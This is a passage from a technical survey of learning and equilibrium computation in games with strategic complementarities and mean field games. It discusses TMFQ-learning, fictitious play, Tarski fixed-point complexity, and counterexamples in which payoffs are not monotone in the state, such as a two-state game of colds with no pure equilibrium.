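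Complementarity still holds when players sometimes slip and play an action they did not intend. If the intended action is more likely than any other single action, G equals a positive multiple of the highest Q plus a positive multiple of the sum of all Qs. The maximisation step from the section on value iteration preserves complementarity in the first term, and addition preserves it in the second.

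T-BR, the algorithm for a known model, is myopic learning in which players sometimes choose actions by mistake. In each round it computes the Q-function for the current population, gives everyone the resulting trembling-hand strategy and moves the population forward by one period. Lee and colleagues use Tarski's theorem to prove that a T-MFE exists and monotonicity to prove that T-BR converges to one.

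They state the convergence theorem for any initial population, but their proof starts from the lowest one. Monotonicity alone does not rule out cycles from other initial populations. The proof also treats the optimal strategy as continuous in the population, as Adlakha and Johari's proof does, and the same repair works here.

### When the game is unknown

Lee and colleagues replace the two steps of T-BR that need the kernel. They assume that players know the payoff function and have a simulator that draws a random next state for any state, action and population state.

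The model-free algorithm, TMFQ-learning, never estimates the kernel. It holds the population at f and simulates a player who moves from state to state, occasionally slipping. After each move from x to x′ with action a, it updates

Q(x, a) ← (1 − α) Q(x, a) + α [π(x, a, f) + β G(x′)],

where the learning rate α falls over time. Once Q has settled, the algorithm simulates many players for one period and uses the frequencies of their new states as the next population.

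The model-based algorithm, GMBL, draws a fixed number of next states for every state-action pair and uses their frequencies as an estimated kernel. It then runs a round of T-BR with this estimate. It has to estimate a new kernel each round because the population has changed, but it does so only for the populations that the process visits.

The online algorithm needs no simulator. All players use the current strategy for one period and pool what they observe, and a central learner computes the next strategy from the pooled data. The population changes before players receive this strategy, so each strategy is one period out of date. If the initial strategy is low enough, the monotone argument still holds, since a rising sequence of strategies still rises when delayed by a period. Slips ensure that players try every action, and a constant inflow of newcomers with random states ensures that they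 visit every state.

### How much data is enough?

If the learning steps are exact, TMFQ-learning converges for the same reason as T-BR. With finite data, an error in one round changes the population in the next, which changes the strategy in the round after. Lee and colleagues bound this process by

error in round k + 1 ≤ (1 + C₂ + C₃D) × error in round k + new error.

C₂ measures how strongly the kernel responds to the population, D how strongly Q does, and C₃ how strongly behaviour responds to Q. Let k₀ be the number of rounds T-BR needs to come close to the T-MFE. The sample bounds contain a constant B that grows like the factor in brackets raised to the power k₀. If the factor is 1.26 and k₀ is 50, B is about 130,000, and the number of samples GMBL needs grows with B². Lee and colleagues cannot say how large k₀ is, because their convergence proof relies on monotonicity, which gives no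 rate of convergence.

The bound would be large even if errors did not accumulate (B = 1). With 25 states, 5 actions, a discount factor of 0.75, k₀ = 50, an accuracy of 0.1 and 95% confidence, it would require roughly 640,000 samples for each state and action, ignoring a constant factor, while the experiments used 500.

A more serious problem is that the assumption behind C₃ fails in almost every game of interest. It requires that a small change in Q always cause a small change in transition probabilities. But if two actions are nearly tied, a tiny change in Q moves most of the probability from one to the other, and if the actions lead to different next states, no finite C₃ covers this. It would be enough to make the weaker assumption that the best action stays ahead of the others by some margin g along the whole T-BR path. C₃ would then be of order 1/g, which makes B even larger.

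Lee and colleagues can remove k₀ from the bound by assuming that one round of play always brings any two populations closer together. But this assumption forces the equilibrium to be unique, so it excludes coordination problems, as diagonal dominance does.

### The experiments

The main experiment models the spread of an infection. Players have a health level from 0 to 24 and choose a protective action from 0 to 4. Each unit of action raises their health by one level and lowers their payoff by 0.01. The probability of infection is c × p, where p falls as the population's average health rises. Infected players usually lose one to three levels. Each period, newcomers with random health replace a tenth of the players. The slip probability is 0.3, and the results are averages over 20 runs.

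With 1,000 players and c = 0.1, the three algorithms ended at the same distribution of health. TMFQ-learning took 1,000 learning steps in each of 5,000 rounds, and GMBL ran for 500 rounds. Raising c from 0.05 to 0.3 and 0.6 moved the population to lower health levels.

This game violates Lee and colleagues' conditions for strategic complementarities, although they call it straightforward to show that it has them. Health follows the linear dynamics that fail stochastic supermodularity. In places, the population's effect on the kernel is also the opposite of what the conditions require. For example, a player at level 5 who takes action 3 reaches level 8 and cannot end below 5 even if infected. The action removes less risk as the others become healthier and infections rarer. The others' health also enters the payoff as a separate term, which does not make a player's own health or action more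 valuable.

In a second experiment, workers in an online marketplace, each at one of 100 quality levels, choose how much effort to put into their reputation. Raising the cost of effort from 0.1 to 0.7 and 1 lowered the final quality. Here too the population's quality only adds a term to everyone's payoff, and it does not affect the kernel, so each worker's best strategy is the same whatever the others do. Both experiments therefore test how well the algorithms solve a single player's problem more than how players learn to coordinate.

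Lee and colleagues also compare the online algorithm with independent Q-learning, in which players learn separately and ignore one another. Independent learners ended with lower average health and at the wrong distribution. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, explains that an independent learner faces a fixed decision problem only while the others' behaviour is fixed, and that behaviour changes while they are learning too. In this experiment, though, a shortage of data probably matters more. The others have little influence, because at c = 0.05 the infection probability is at most 5%. Over 5,000 rounds, an independent learner sees only 5,000 transitions, while 1,000 players who pool their data see 5 million.

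### Responding to the average of past play

In fictitious play, players know their own payoffs, see what the others do, and best respond to the frequencies of those past actions. Averaging can stop the endless swapping between Low and High from the first section. High is the best response whenever the other player has chosen it more than a third of the time. After two rounds each player has seen one Low and one High, so both choose High from then on.

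Milgrom and Roberts's theorem implies that fictitious play in a supermodular game ends up between the least and greatest equilibria. It is harder to determine whether play always converges when these differ. In an unpublished 1992 paper, Krishna claimed that it does in games that also have diminishing returns, meaning that each further increase in a player's own action adds less to that player's payoff than the one before. The proof relied on a particular rule for breaking ties. Berger later removed the rule for two-player games and weakened the complementarity condition to its ordinal version, in which a higher action that is better than a lower one remains better when the rival's action rises.

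Berger also proved convergence for small games without assuming diminishing returns. Biggar and Shames (2025), in *Preference graphs*, explain the idea. Suppose players update in turn. If a player preferred action a, then saw the rival play r and switched to b, the only change in the rival's average play is the added weight on r. So b must be better than a against r, the rival's current action. Every switch is an improvement, and if improvements can never form a cycle, play must stop at a pure equilibrium.

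Berger showed that no such cycle exists in a two-player game with ordinal complementarities if one player has at most three actions, or if both have at most four. A game in which one player has four actions and the other has five shows that this method does not extend beyond these sizes. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3, 4 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
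| **2** | 2, 2 | 2, 4 | 3, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 3 |
| **3** | 1, 2 | 0, 4 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |
| **4** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 3, 4 |

If play starts at row 2 and column 4, the column player gains by moving to column 5, and the row player then gains by moving to row 3. Next, the column player gains by moving to column 2, the row player by moving to row 4, and the column player by moving to column 4. The row player then moves back to row 2, which completes the cycle.

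Fictitious play is unlikely to follow this cycle. Row 3 is a best response only if the column player has chosen columns 1 and 5 equally often and no other column. Without row 3, the row player has three actions and Berger's theorem applies. So although the method of proof fails for this game, the game is not a counterexample to convergence. Biggar and Shames know of no result that settles whether fictitious play converges in larger games without diminishing returns.

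Fictitious play is called stochastic when players' responses are slightly random. *Learning with Minimal Information in Continuous Games* (Bervoets, Bravo and Faure, 2018) reports that Benaïm and Faure proved in 2012 that stochastic fictitious play converges in supermodular games.

### Fictitious play in a bank run

*Entropy Regularization in Mean-Field Games of Optimal Stopping* extends fictitious play to games in which very many players each choose when to stop, such as depositors deciding when to withdraw their money. Staying is worth more when more of the other players stay. A strategy is a path ξₜ, the probability of having stopped by time t. An entropy term in the payoff rewards players for spreading out this probability. The theorem for supermodular games also assumes that the best response is unique.

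In each round, players best respond to the average behaviour in all earlier rounds. Suppose the process starts with everyone stopping immediately. The first response cannot be earlier than this, so the average moves later, which makes staying more attractive and delays the next response. Each new response is at least as late as all previous ones, so adding it can only move the average later. The process converges to the equilibrium with the earliest stopping. If it starts with nobody stopping before the end, it converges to the equilibrium with the latest stopping. The theorem does not cover starting points in between.

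As the weight on entropy goes to zero, the equilibria approach those of the original game, at least along a subsequence. The players in this model still compute exact best responses, so they must know the game. The paper presents its results as a foundation for methods that don't require this knowledge.

### Learners who see only their own payoffs

Some players may not know the payoff function, observe the others' actions or even realise that they are in a game. Bervoets and colleagues, citing Posch (1997), note that simple reinforcement learning can then fail to reach equilibrium even in a supermodular game with two players and two actions each. When one or both players have a dominant action, so that the equilibrium is unique, learning can still settle with positive probability on any of the other combinations of actions.

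Even with complementarities, players can stop trying the better action before they learn that it is better. Suppose two players each choose Low or High with equal probability at first. After earning a payoff u between 0 and 1, a player moves the probability of the action just taken a fraction u of the way towards 1. Both players earn 0.5 if both choose Low and 0.9 if both choose High. If they differ, the one who chose High earns 0.6 and the other earns 0.7. High is dominant, and the gain from choosing it rises from 0.1 to 0.2 when the other player also chooses High. But if both choose Low, each player's probability of Low rises to 0.75, and if both choose Low again, it rises to 0.875. The probability that both choose Low forever is (0.5 × 0.75 × 0.875 × …)², which is about 0.29², or 0.08.

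Bervoets and colleagues propose a rule under which players keep exploring, for games in which actions are nonnegative numbers. In round n, each player i raises or lowers the current action xᵢ by 1/(n + 1) at random and observes how the payoff changes. The player then moves from xᵢ in the direction just tried if the payoff rose, and in the opposite direction if it fell. The size of the move is xᵢ times the change in payoff, which keeps actions positive.

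All players experiment at the same time, so a player's payoff may rise because of what somebody else did. Let eᵢ be 1 if player i tried a higher action and −1 if a lower one. Player i's move is then approximately

xᵢ/(n + 1) × [∂uᵢ/∂xᵢ + Σ eᵢeⱼ ∂uᵢ/∂xⱼ],

where the sum runs over the other players j. The sum averages zero because the players' experiments are independent, so on average each player climbs their own payoff.

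Bervoets and colleagues prove that, in games with strategic complements, the process cannot converge to an unstable equilibrium, and that it converges to a stable one with probability 1 under a condition on who affects whom. They assume that each player's payoff has a single peak in the player's own action, that effects between two players have the same sign in both directions, that every player wants to raise their action from zero, and that actions do not grow without limit.

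The condition is that one cannot split the players into two groups such that players affect only members of the other group. A two-player game always fails it, since each player forms a group. The random part of both players' moves then contains the same product e₁e₂, so if each benefits from the other's action, this part moves both actions up or both down. The process might then get stuck in an unstable set that it could leave only if the players moved in opposite directions. With three players who all affect one another, the random part can move the process in every direction.

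Learning still converges in the two-player effort game from the first section. When either player changes effort, the change in that player's payoff equals the change in the same function, a + b + 0.5ab − a²/2 − b²/2, and another theorem in the paper proves convergence for such games. All these results concern one-shot games played repeatedly, not games in which a state carries the effects of today's experiment into later periods.

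### How long can it take?

In a game with complementarities, players who start from their lowest actions and repeatedly best-respond always rise to an equilibrium, but this can take many rounds. Suppose two players choose whole numbers a and b from 1 to N, and each wants to be exactly one above the other. Their best responses are b + 1 and a + 1, capped at N, so the game has complementarities. From (1, 1) they need N − 1 rounds to reach the only equilibrium, (N, N).

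In the effort game, by contrast, the distance to equilibrium halves every round. Starting from zero, both players are within 0.02 of the equilibrium after seven rounds. Fictitious play needs about 12,700 rounds to bring the average of past play equally close, because each new action has less weight in that average than the one before.

An analyst who only wants to find an equilibrium can use a faster method than simulating the players' learning. For a nondecreasing map F on the numbers 1 to N, the analyst evaluates F at the midpoint m. If F(m) is above m, there is a fixed point between F(m) and N. If it is below, there is one between 1 and F(m). Each evaluation halves the range left to search, so 20 are enough for a million points, whereas applying F repeatedly from 1 can take a million.

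In several dimensions, one can fix the last coordinate, find a fixed point in the others, and then move the last coordinate up or down. Etessami, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria*, credit this method to Dang, Qi and Ye. With N points in each of d dimensions, it takes about (log₂ N)ᵈ evaluations, while climbing takes at most (N − 1)d. With a million points in each dimension, the method needs about 400 evaluations in two dimensions but about 10 trillion in ten, where climbing needs at most 10 million.

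Etessami and colleagues proved that even randomised methods need on the order of (log N)² evaluations to find a Tarski fixed point in two dimensions. They also showed that finding a pure equilibrium of a supermodular game is essentially as hard. With two players, one of whom chooses a single number, about log N steps are enough.

These shortcuts find an equilibrium, but not necessarily the least or the greatest one. If a map sends every point below the top either to itself or to the next point up, the least fixed point is the first point that maps to itself, and in the worst case finding it requires checking every point. The equilibria that the comparative-statics theorems describe are therefore the hard ones to compute. The same example shows why it is hard to tell whether the equilibrium is unique, a question that *Computations and Complexities of Tarski's Fixed Points and Supermodular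 Games* (2020) examines. Uniqueness matters for learning because it guarantees convergence from any starting point.

For a long time it was unclear how the number of evaluations needed to find any fixed point grows with the dimension d. Earlier work had reduced the exponent of log N from d to about two thirds of d, and *Improved Upper Bounds for Finding Tarski Fixed Points* (2022) reduced it to about half of d. In October 2026, Chen, Li and colleagues showed in *Tarski Fixed Points in Quasi-FPT Queries* that the exponent needed grows only like log d. Their algorithm uses on the order of 5ᵈ(log N)^⌈log d⌉ evaluations, where ⌈log d⌉ is log d rounded up. They also proved that no method that only evaluates the map can find a fixed point in a number of evaluations polynomial in d and log N, even if the fixed point is unique.

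The factor 5ᵈ makes this advance more theoretical than practical. With 16 dimensions and a million points in each, the formula gives about 2 × 10¹⁶ evaluations, while climbing from the bottom needs at most 16 million.

The lower bound is a worst case over all nondecreasing maps. Chen and colleagues contrast it with contractions, maps that bring any two points closer together by a fixed factor, whose fixed points can be approximated with polynomially many evaluations. Assumptions like diagonal dominance, which limit how strongly players respond to one another, can therefore give faster convergence as well as a unique equilibrium. Complementarity alone determines the direction of movement and where it stops, but puts no useful limit on how long it takes.

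## What breaks when payoffs are not monotone in the state?

Most of the existence theorems so far assume that a player's current payoff never falls when the player's own state rises. This suits states like capital, reputation or the security of a computer, but not a state that measures something bad, such as an illness, or one that is best at an intermediate level, such as a position close to everybody else's. The theorem of Balbus and colleagues for finitely many players does not need the assumption, but only because actions in their model affect the next state solely by changing the risk of falling into a worst state worth zero. Without a structure of this kind, a game that violates the assumption can have no pure-strategy equilibrium, and myopic learning can cycle forever.

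### Where the proofs use the assumption

Suppose there are two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, to act or not to act. The chance of being in state 1 next period depends on the player's action and on the share m of players in state 1, but not on the player's own current state. Acting costs c and raises this chance by Δq(m). Let D(m) be the value of being in state 1 instead of state 0 when the share stays at m. The gain from acting is then

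βD(m)Δq(m) − c.

As m rises, this gain changes at the rate

β(D′Δq + DΔq′),

where a prime marks the rate of change with m.

The current state has no effect on the next one, so D is the difference in current payoffs between the two states. If the other complementarity conditions hold, the first term in the bracket is never negative, because payoff complementarity means that D does not fall as m rises and a monotone kernel means that Δq is not negative. Kernel complementarity makes Δq′ nonnegative, so the second term takes the sign of D. The difference D is nonnegative at every m exactly when the payoff does not fall with the state.

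When other players are in higher states, a player's action has more influence on that player's next state. This gives the player a reason to choose a higher action if high states are good, and a lower one if they are bad.

The sum can stay nonnegative even if D is negative, as long as the first term is large enough. With the kernel of the two-state game in the section on myopic learning, the chance of state 1 is 0.1 + 0.2a + 0.1m + 0.4am, so Δq is 0.2 + 0.4m. If being in state 1 gives a payoff of 2m − 1, the product DΔq is 0.8m² − 0.2, which rises with m even though state 1 is the worse state for m below one half. If the payoff is m − 1 instead, the product is 0.4m² − 0.2m − 0.2, which falls until m reaches 0.25. Monotone payoffs are therefore sufficient but not necessary. With them, a modeller only has to check the signs of the two effects, but without them the modeller has to compare their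 sizes.

Adlakha and Johari's proof also needs payoffs to increase in the state in order to show that a player's action increases with their own state. Suppose the chance of state 1 is 0.1 + 0.2a + 0.1x + 0.4ax, where x is the player's own state, the payoff is 0.27a − x and the discount factor is 0.9. Acting raises the chance of moving to the bad state, state 1, by 0.2 in state 0 and by 0.6 in state 1. Under the optimal policy, the value of state 1 is 1.17 lower than that of state 0, so the expected discounted loss from acting is 0.21 in state 0 and 0.63 in state 1. The reward for acting is 0.27, so the player acts only in state 0.

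The optimal action therefore falls as the state rises. Players in state 0 today reach state 1 with probability 0.3, and players in state 1 stay there with probability 0.2, so a larger share of players in state 1 today leads to a smaller share tomorrow. The existence proof for very many players requires the opposite, because it applies Tarski's theorem to how the population moves under a fixed strategy. In this example the share still settles at 0.27, because no player's choice depends on the others.

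### A game with no pure equilibrium

With the population included again, the kernel is 0.1 + 0.2a + 0.1m + 0.4am and the discount factor is still 0.9, but the payoff changes from x − 0.27a to 0.27a − x. State 1 could be having a cold and the action could be going out. An evening out adds 0.27 to the payoff, a cold subtracts 1, and going out raises the chance of a cold by more when more people have colds.

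Of Adlakha and Johari's complementarity conditions, only the requirement that payoffs rise with the state fails. The payoff has no interaction between state, action and population, so the conditions on how these interact hold with equality. The kernel is the same as before.

Here D is −1. Going out raises the chance of a cold by 0.2 + 0.4m, at an expected discounted cost of 0.18 + 0.36m. When m is below 0.25, this cost is less than 0.27, so everybody goes out and the share with colds next period is 0.3 + 0.5m. When m is above 0.25, everybody stays in, and the next share is 0.1 + 0.1m. The threshold is the same as in the original game, but people now go out below it instead of above it.

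| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share, starting from 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.365 | 0.137 | 0.368 |
| Share, starting from 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.138 | 0.369 | 0.137 |

The share crosses the threshold every period, because it is at least 0.3 after everybody goes out and at most 0.2 after everybody stays in. From any start except 0.25, myopic learning therefore converges to a cycle between about 0.137 and 0.368, and the share's distance from the cycle shrinks by a factor of 20 every two periods. Best-response dynamics again give the same numbers.

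Players would make the same choices, and the cycle would continue, even if they foresaw all of it instead of assuming that the share will stay where it is. A cold lowers a player's payoff by 1 whatever the others do later, so a player only needs to know today's share, which everyone sees.

No pure equilibrium exists. If everybody always goes out, the share of people with colds settles at 0.6, where staying in is better. If nobody does, it settles at 1/9, where going out is better. At 0.25 people are indifferent, so they could let their choice depend on whether they have a cold. But the next share is 0.35 if only healthy people go out and 0.2 if only people with colds do, so neither strategy keeps it at 0.25. Adlakha and Johari define a strategy as one action for each state, so by their definition the game has no mean field equilibrium.

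It does have a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which each person goes out with probability 5/12. The share then stays at 0.125 + 0.3 × 5/12 = 0.25, and nobody has a reason to change. In discrete time this equilibrium is unstable, because if the share is 0.26, everybody stays at home and the next share is 0.126.

### Choosing a different order

An obvious response is to count health as the higher state. The order on actions is also a choice, so there are four possibilities.

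| Higher state and higher action | Does the payoff rise with the state? | Does a higher action lead to a higher state? | Does this effect grow with the population state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having a cold, going out | No | Yes | Yes |
| Being healthy, staying in | Yes | Yes | No |
| Being healthy, going out | Yes | No | Yes |
| Having a cold, staying in | No | No | No |

Reversing both orders, as in the second row, looks the most natural. The payoff becomes monotone, but the kernel now has decreasing differences. Staying in raises the chance of being healthy by 0.6 − 0.4h, where h is the healthy share, so it protects people less when fewer others are ill.

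More elaborate orders, such as one that ranks 0.3 above 0.6 or leaves some shares unranked, cannot help either. If some order made the set of shares a complete lattice and the map from today's share to tomorrow's nondecreasing, then by Tarski's theorem some share would map to itself. None does, whichever of their pure strategies the players use when they are indifferent. Echenique makes the corresponding point about one-shot games, where a finite game without a pure equilibrium cannot have strategic complementarities under any order. In matching pennies, if heads ranks below tails for both players, one player's best response is increasing and the other's is decreasing. Reversing the ranking for one player swaps which best response is decreasing.

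By Echenique's test, a game with exactly one equilibrium and unique best responses has an order that ranks all strategy profiles and makes best responses nondecreasing if and only if best-response play never returns to a profile other than the equilibrium. A cycle is therefore a sign that relabelling will not make best responses nondecreasing, and one can look for cycles by simulation before trying out orders.

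### When the cycle disappears

The cycle depends on everyone reacting to the same number at the same moment. Suppose instead that each person's health changes at random moments, independently of other people's and on average once per unit of time, with the same probabilities as before. With a discount rate of 1/9, the next change has a weight of 1/(1 + 1/9) = 0.9, so the threshold is still 0.25. The share rises at a rate of 0.175 just below the threshold and falls at a rate of 0.125 just above it. It therefore reaches 0.25 and stays there, with 5/12 of people going out at any time.

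This is an example of the continuous-time myopic adjustment that Neumann studied. Neumann's local convergence theorem does not cover it, because more than one strategy is optimal at the equilibrium. But Neumann also shows that, in games with two relevant strategies, a population can converge to a mixed equilibrium from every starting point. Here the population can no longer jump over the threshold, so the mixed equilibrium that repels it in discrete time attracts it.

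*Computing and Learning Stationary Mean Field Equilibria with Low-Dimensional Interactions* (Light, 2025) examines the same problem in computation, where researchers often use myopic learning to find a mean field equilibrium numerically. It gives a two-state example in which players make no choices. The probability of moving to state 1 is the share of players in state 2, so a share of 0.3 becomes 0.7, then 0.3 again, and so on. Here the kernel itself causes the reversal, whereas in the example of the colds the kernel is monotone and the reversal comes from behaviour. Light finds that such cycles also occur in standard models of competition between firms.

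A common remedy is to move the population only part of the way in each round, but Light describes a family of examples in which this fails. In one, the probability of being in state 2 next period is 2.5 − 4s, limited to between 0 and 1, where s is the current share in state 2. Even if the population moves only halfway in each round, the share ends up alternating between 1/3 and 2/3.

In the example with colds, moving only a tenth of the way narrows the cycle but does not end it, because everybody still switches behaviour at once when the share crosses 0.25. The share rises by about 0.0175 when it is just below this threshold and falls by about 0.0125 when it is just above, so it keeps crossing.

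Light removes the jump by adding a small payoff for randomising, known as entropy regularisation. If λ is the weight on this payoff, people in the example go out with probability

1 / (1 + exp(0.36(m − 0.25)/λ)),

which falls smoothly from nearly 1 to nearly 0 around the threshold. A continuous map from shares to shares always has a fixed point, so an equilibrium exists for every positive λ. With λ = 0.05, myopic learning also converges to it, at a share of 0.27 with 46% of people going out. With λ = 0.01, behaviour is still too abrupt, and the share alternates between 0.142 and 0.366, although there is an equilibrium at 0.257.

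If players interact only through a single number, like the share here, an analyst can find an equilibrium by bisection even when learning would cycle. If players expect a share of 0.5, hardly anyone goes out and the resulting share is 0.15, so an equilibrium must lie below 0.5. If they expect 0.25, the resulting share is 0.275, so one lies above 0.25. Ten such trials locate an equilibrium to within 0.001. Light proves that this method always converges to an approximate equilibrium, without assuming monotonicity or a contraction property, and extends it to cases where the analyst can only simulate the game. When players interact through a few numbers, Light replaces bisection with a search over a grid.

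Some predictions also survive. If the value of an evening out rises from 0.27 to 0.30, the share in the mixed equilibrium rises from 0.25 to 0.33. Light derives general comparative statics for games in which players interact through a single number, without assuming that the equilibrium map is monotone. But bisection only lets an outside analyst calculate the equilibrium. It does not explain how players would get there, as myopic learning does for games with complementarities.

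### A repair when the others do not move a player's state

In the formula at the start of this section, Δq′ is zero if the population has no influence on the kernel, so the sign of D no longer matters. Adlakha and Johari show more generally that, in the separable games of the section on value iteration, the benefit v(x, f) need not rise with x if the kernel depends only on the destination h and not on the population state f.

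Each of these restrictions replaces one use of the old assumption. Treating the destination as the choice removes the interaction between state and action from the kernel, and excluding f from the kernel removes the interaction with the population.

A higher population can affect the averaging step of value iteration through the value function V and through the kernel. Handling the kernel effect required V to increase in the state, but here the kernel does not shift with the population. The proof therefore needs only the effect through V, which depends on how V changes when the population rises, so V itself can rise or fall with the state.

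The rest of the proof is unchanged, so equilibria exist. Given continuity, myopic learning from the lowest and highest states converges to the least and greatest equilibria.

Suppose, for example, that players want to be in the same state as most others. The payoff is −(x − m)² − 0.072a, where m is the share of players in state 1. The chance of state 1 next period is 0.1 + 0.8a, and the discount factor is again 0.9. Being in state 1 instead of state 0 is worth m² − (1 − m)² = 2m − 1, which is negative when fewer than half of the players are in state 1. Acting is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × (2m − 1) = 0.72(2m − 1), which exceeds 0.072 when m is above 0.55, so players act above that share. If everybody acts, the share is 0.9, and if nobody does, it is 0.1. Both are equilibria, and myopic learning reaches one of them in one period from any start other than 0.55.

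State 1 is the worse state in the low equilibrium and the better one in the high equilibrium, so no relabelling of the states makes the payoff monotone. The game still behaves like any other game with complementarities, including having an unstable equilibrium between the low and high ones, at 0.55, where 9/16 of the players act.

Dianetti and colleagues give a similar family of two-state examples for finite-horizon games. Players control their chance of reaching the high state and incur a terminal cost φψ(m), where m is the final share of the population in the high state. The factor φ is larger in the low state, and ψ is nondecreasing but may jump and take negative values. If φ is 1 in the low state and 0 in the high state, and ψ(m) = m − 0.5, the high state costs more until half the population is in it. Every game in this family has a least and a greatest equilibrium, and again the population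 affects only the costs.

The proof works in slightly more cases than Adlakha and Johari state. Suppose that with probability 0.1 a player copies the state of a randomly chosen other player, regardless of their own choice of destination, and otherwise moves as before. The population then affects the kernel, but not how the choice of h changes it, so the expected future value still has increasing differences in h and f. A higher population still leads to higher states next period, as the other steps of the proof require.

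### The coordination game

Adlakha and Johari's main application of this repair is a game that Huang, Malhamé and Caines studied in control engineering. Each player has a state x between −M and M and wants to be close to the average state η of the others. The payoff is

−(x − η)² − a²,

and the state follows the linear dynamics x′ = Ax + Ba + W, cut off at −M and M. Moving from state 1 to state 2 changes the first part of the payoff by −3 if η is 0 and by +3 if η is 3. The payoff therefore has the required complementarity with the population, although it rises with x only below the average. The dynamics don't depend on the other players, so the repair applies. An equilibrium exists, and myopic learning from the lowest and highest states converges.

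The first version of the game allows only nonnegative actions and assumes that the noise has a negative mean, so players have to exert effort to avoid drifting down. The theorem does not show where they end up, so consider a simple case in which A = B = 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the state falls by exactly 1 each period unless the player acts. A player who faces a fixed average η, far from the limits of the range, would settle 1/9 below it, because staying slightly below the average postpones some of the effort needed each period to hold a position.

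No equilibrium exists in the interior of the range, because everybody wants to be slightly below the average, which is impossible. Under myopic learning, a population that starts at the top moves down by about 0.065 per period, so with M = 10 it takes about 300 periods to get close to −M. There, players do better to stop acting and rest at the bottom. In the only equilibrium, everybody is at −M and makes no effort. This is also the best outcome for all of them, since they care about being together and not about where.

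In the second version, the noise has mean zero and players can move in both directions, so the cost a² is no longer nondecreasing in a. This violates one of the conditions for separable games, but Adlakha and Johari check directly that the step requiring it still works. With linear dynamics and any convex cost, monotone or not, the added cost of raising the destination is smaller from a higher state.

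In this version, almost any average η is an equilibrium, except close to the limits −M and M, where the cut-off matters. With A = B = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, a player's best response to a fixed average, away from the limits, is to close 59% of the gap to it each period. If the players are spread around η, those above it move down and those below it move up. These moves cancel out, so the average stays at η. With noise of plus or minus 1, players end up scattered around the average with a standard deviation of about 1.1.

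Adlakha and Johari see their convergence result as support for distributed control, in which many separate agents each follow a myopic rule and still reach a common state. The players do reach a common state, but it is wherever their average was at the start. Learning that starts from the lowest states ends near the bottom of the range, and learning that starts from the highest ends near the top, so the bounds given by the least and greatest equilibria rule out very few outcomes.

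The limits on states and actions matter for existence. Dianetti and colleagues show that the continuous-time version with quadratic costs of this kind also has the required complementarity, even though its costs are not monotone in the state. But their theorem covers it only if the players' controls are bounded. They cite a known counterexample with unbounded controls, in which a solution may not exist. Without bounds, the set of possible populations need not have the highest and lowest elements that Tarski's theorem requires.

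### Models that stay uncovered

The repair excludes games in which the population changes how much a player's action affects the player's own state, unless higher states are also better. Many models of contagion have this feature. Adlakha and Johari's computer-security game does not, because an infection causes a one-off loss but doesn't change the machine's security level, so other machines affect only its payoff. If the infection is the state, as in the example with colds, the transition probabilities depend on the population.

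Whether protection is a strategic complement also depends on what it protects against. In the security game, it protects against direct breaches and is worth more when the others are safe. A vaccine or a mask instead protects against catching an illness from others. If it cuts the probability of infection from an infected contact by 0.1, it prevents an infection with probability 0.1m, where m is the infected share, so it is worth less when the others are safe. This kind of protection is a strategic substitute, and neither the original theorem nor the repair covers it.

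Models in which other players push a player's state up or down are a mixed case. Dianetti and colleagues treat one in which a player's state grows at a rate equal to the player's control plus a term that rises with the population. The state is then the product of E, which the player controls, and M, which the population determines. The cost of being in the state is EMψ. They assume that ψ is negative and falls as the population rises, so higher states benefit the player, and more so when the population is high. The benefit per unit of E is −Mψ, which rises with the population because both M and −ψ do.

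If ψ were positive, higher states would be bad, and a falling ψ would no longer be enough. Suppose a higher population lowers ψ from 3 to 2 but doubles M from 1 to 2. The cost of each unit of E rises from 3 to 4, so players choose a lower E when the population is higher. This is the same sign problem as in the two-state formula.

When a player is aiming for a target, a push from the others can also replace the player's own effort. Suppose the next state is a + m, where a is the player's effort and m is the others' push, and its value is −(a + m − 2)². Raising a from 0 to 1 gains 3 if m is 0 but only 1 if m is 1, because the others have already moved the player halfway to the target. Dianetti and colleagues can add the population's push to the player's own because the cost in their example is linear in the state, so a unit of effort is worth the same wherever the player is.

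Fewer results hold for coordination games with finitely many players than for those with large populations. Each player's expected future value still has complementarities between the players' destinations, but payoffs do not rise with the others' choices, because a rival who moves up can hurt a player who is further down. The theorems for small games need this monotonicity or a similar condition, so none of them covers two or three players who want to stay close to each other. For large populations, the change of variables works only in one dimension, which excludes players who want to match the others in two respects at once, such as the price and quality of a product.
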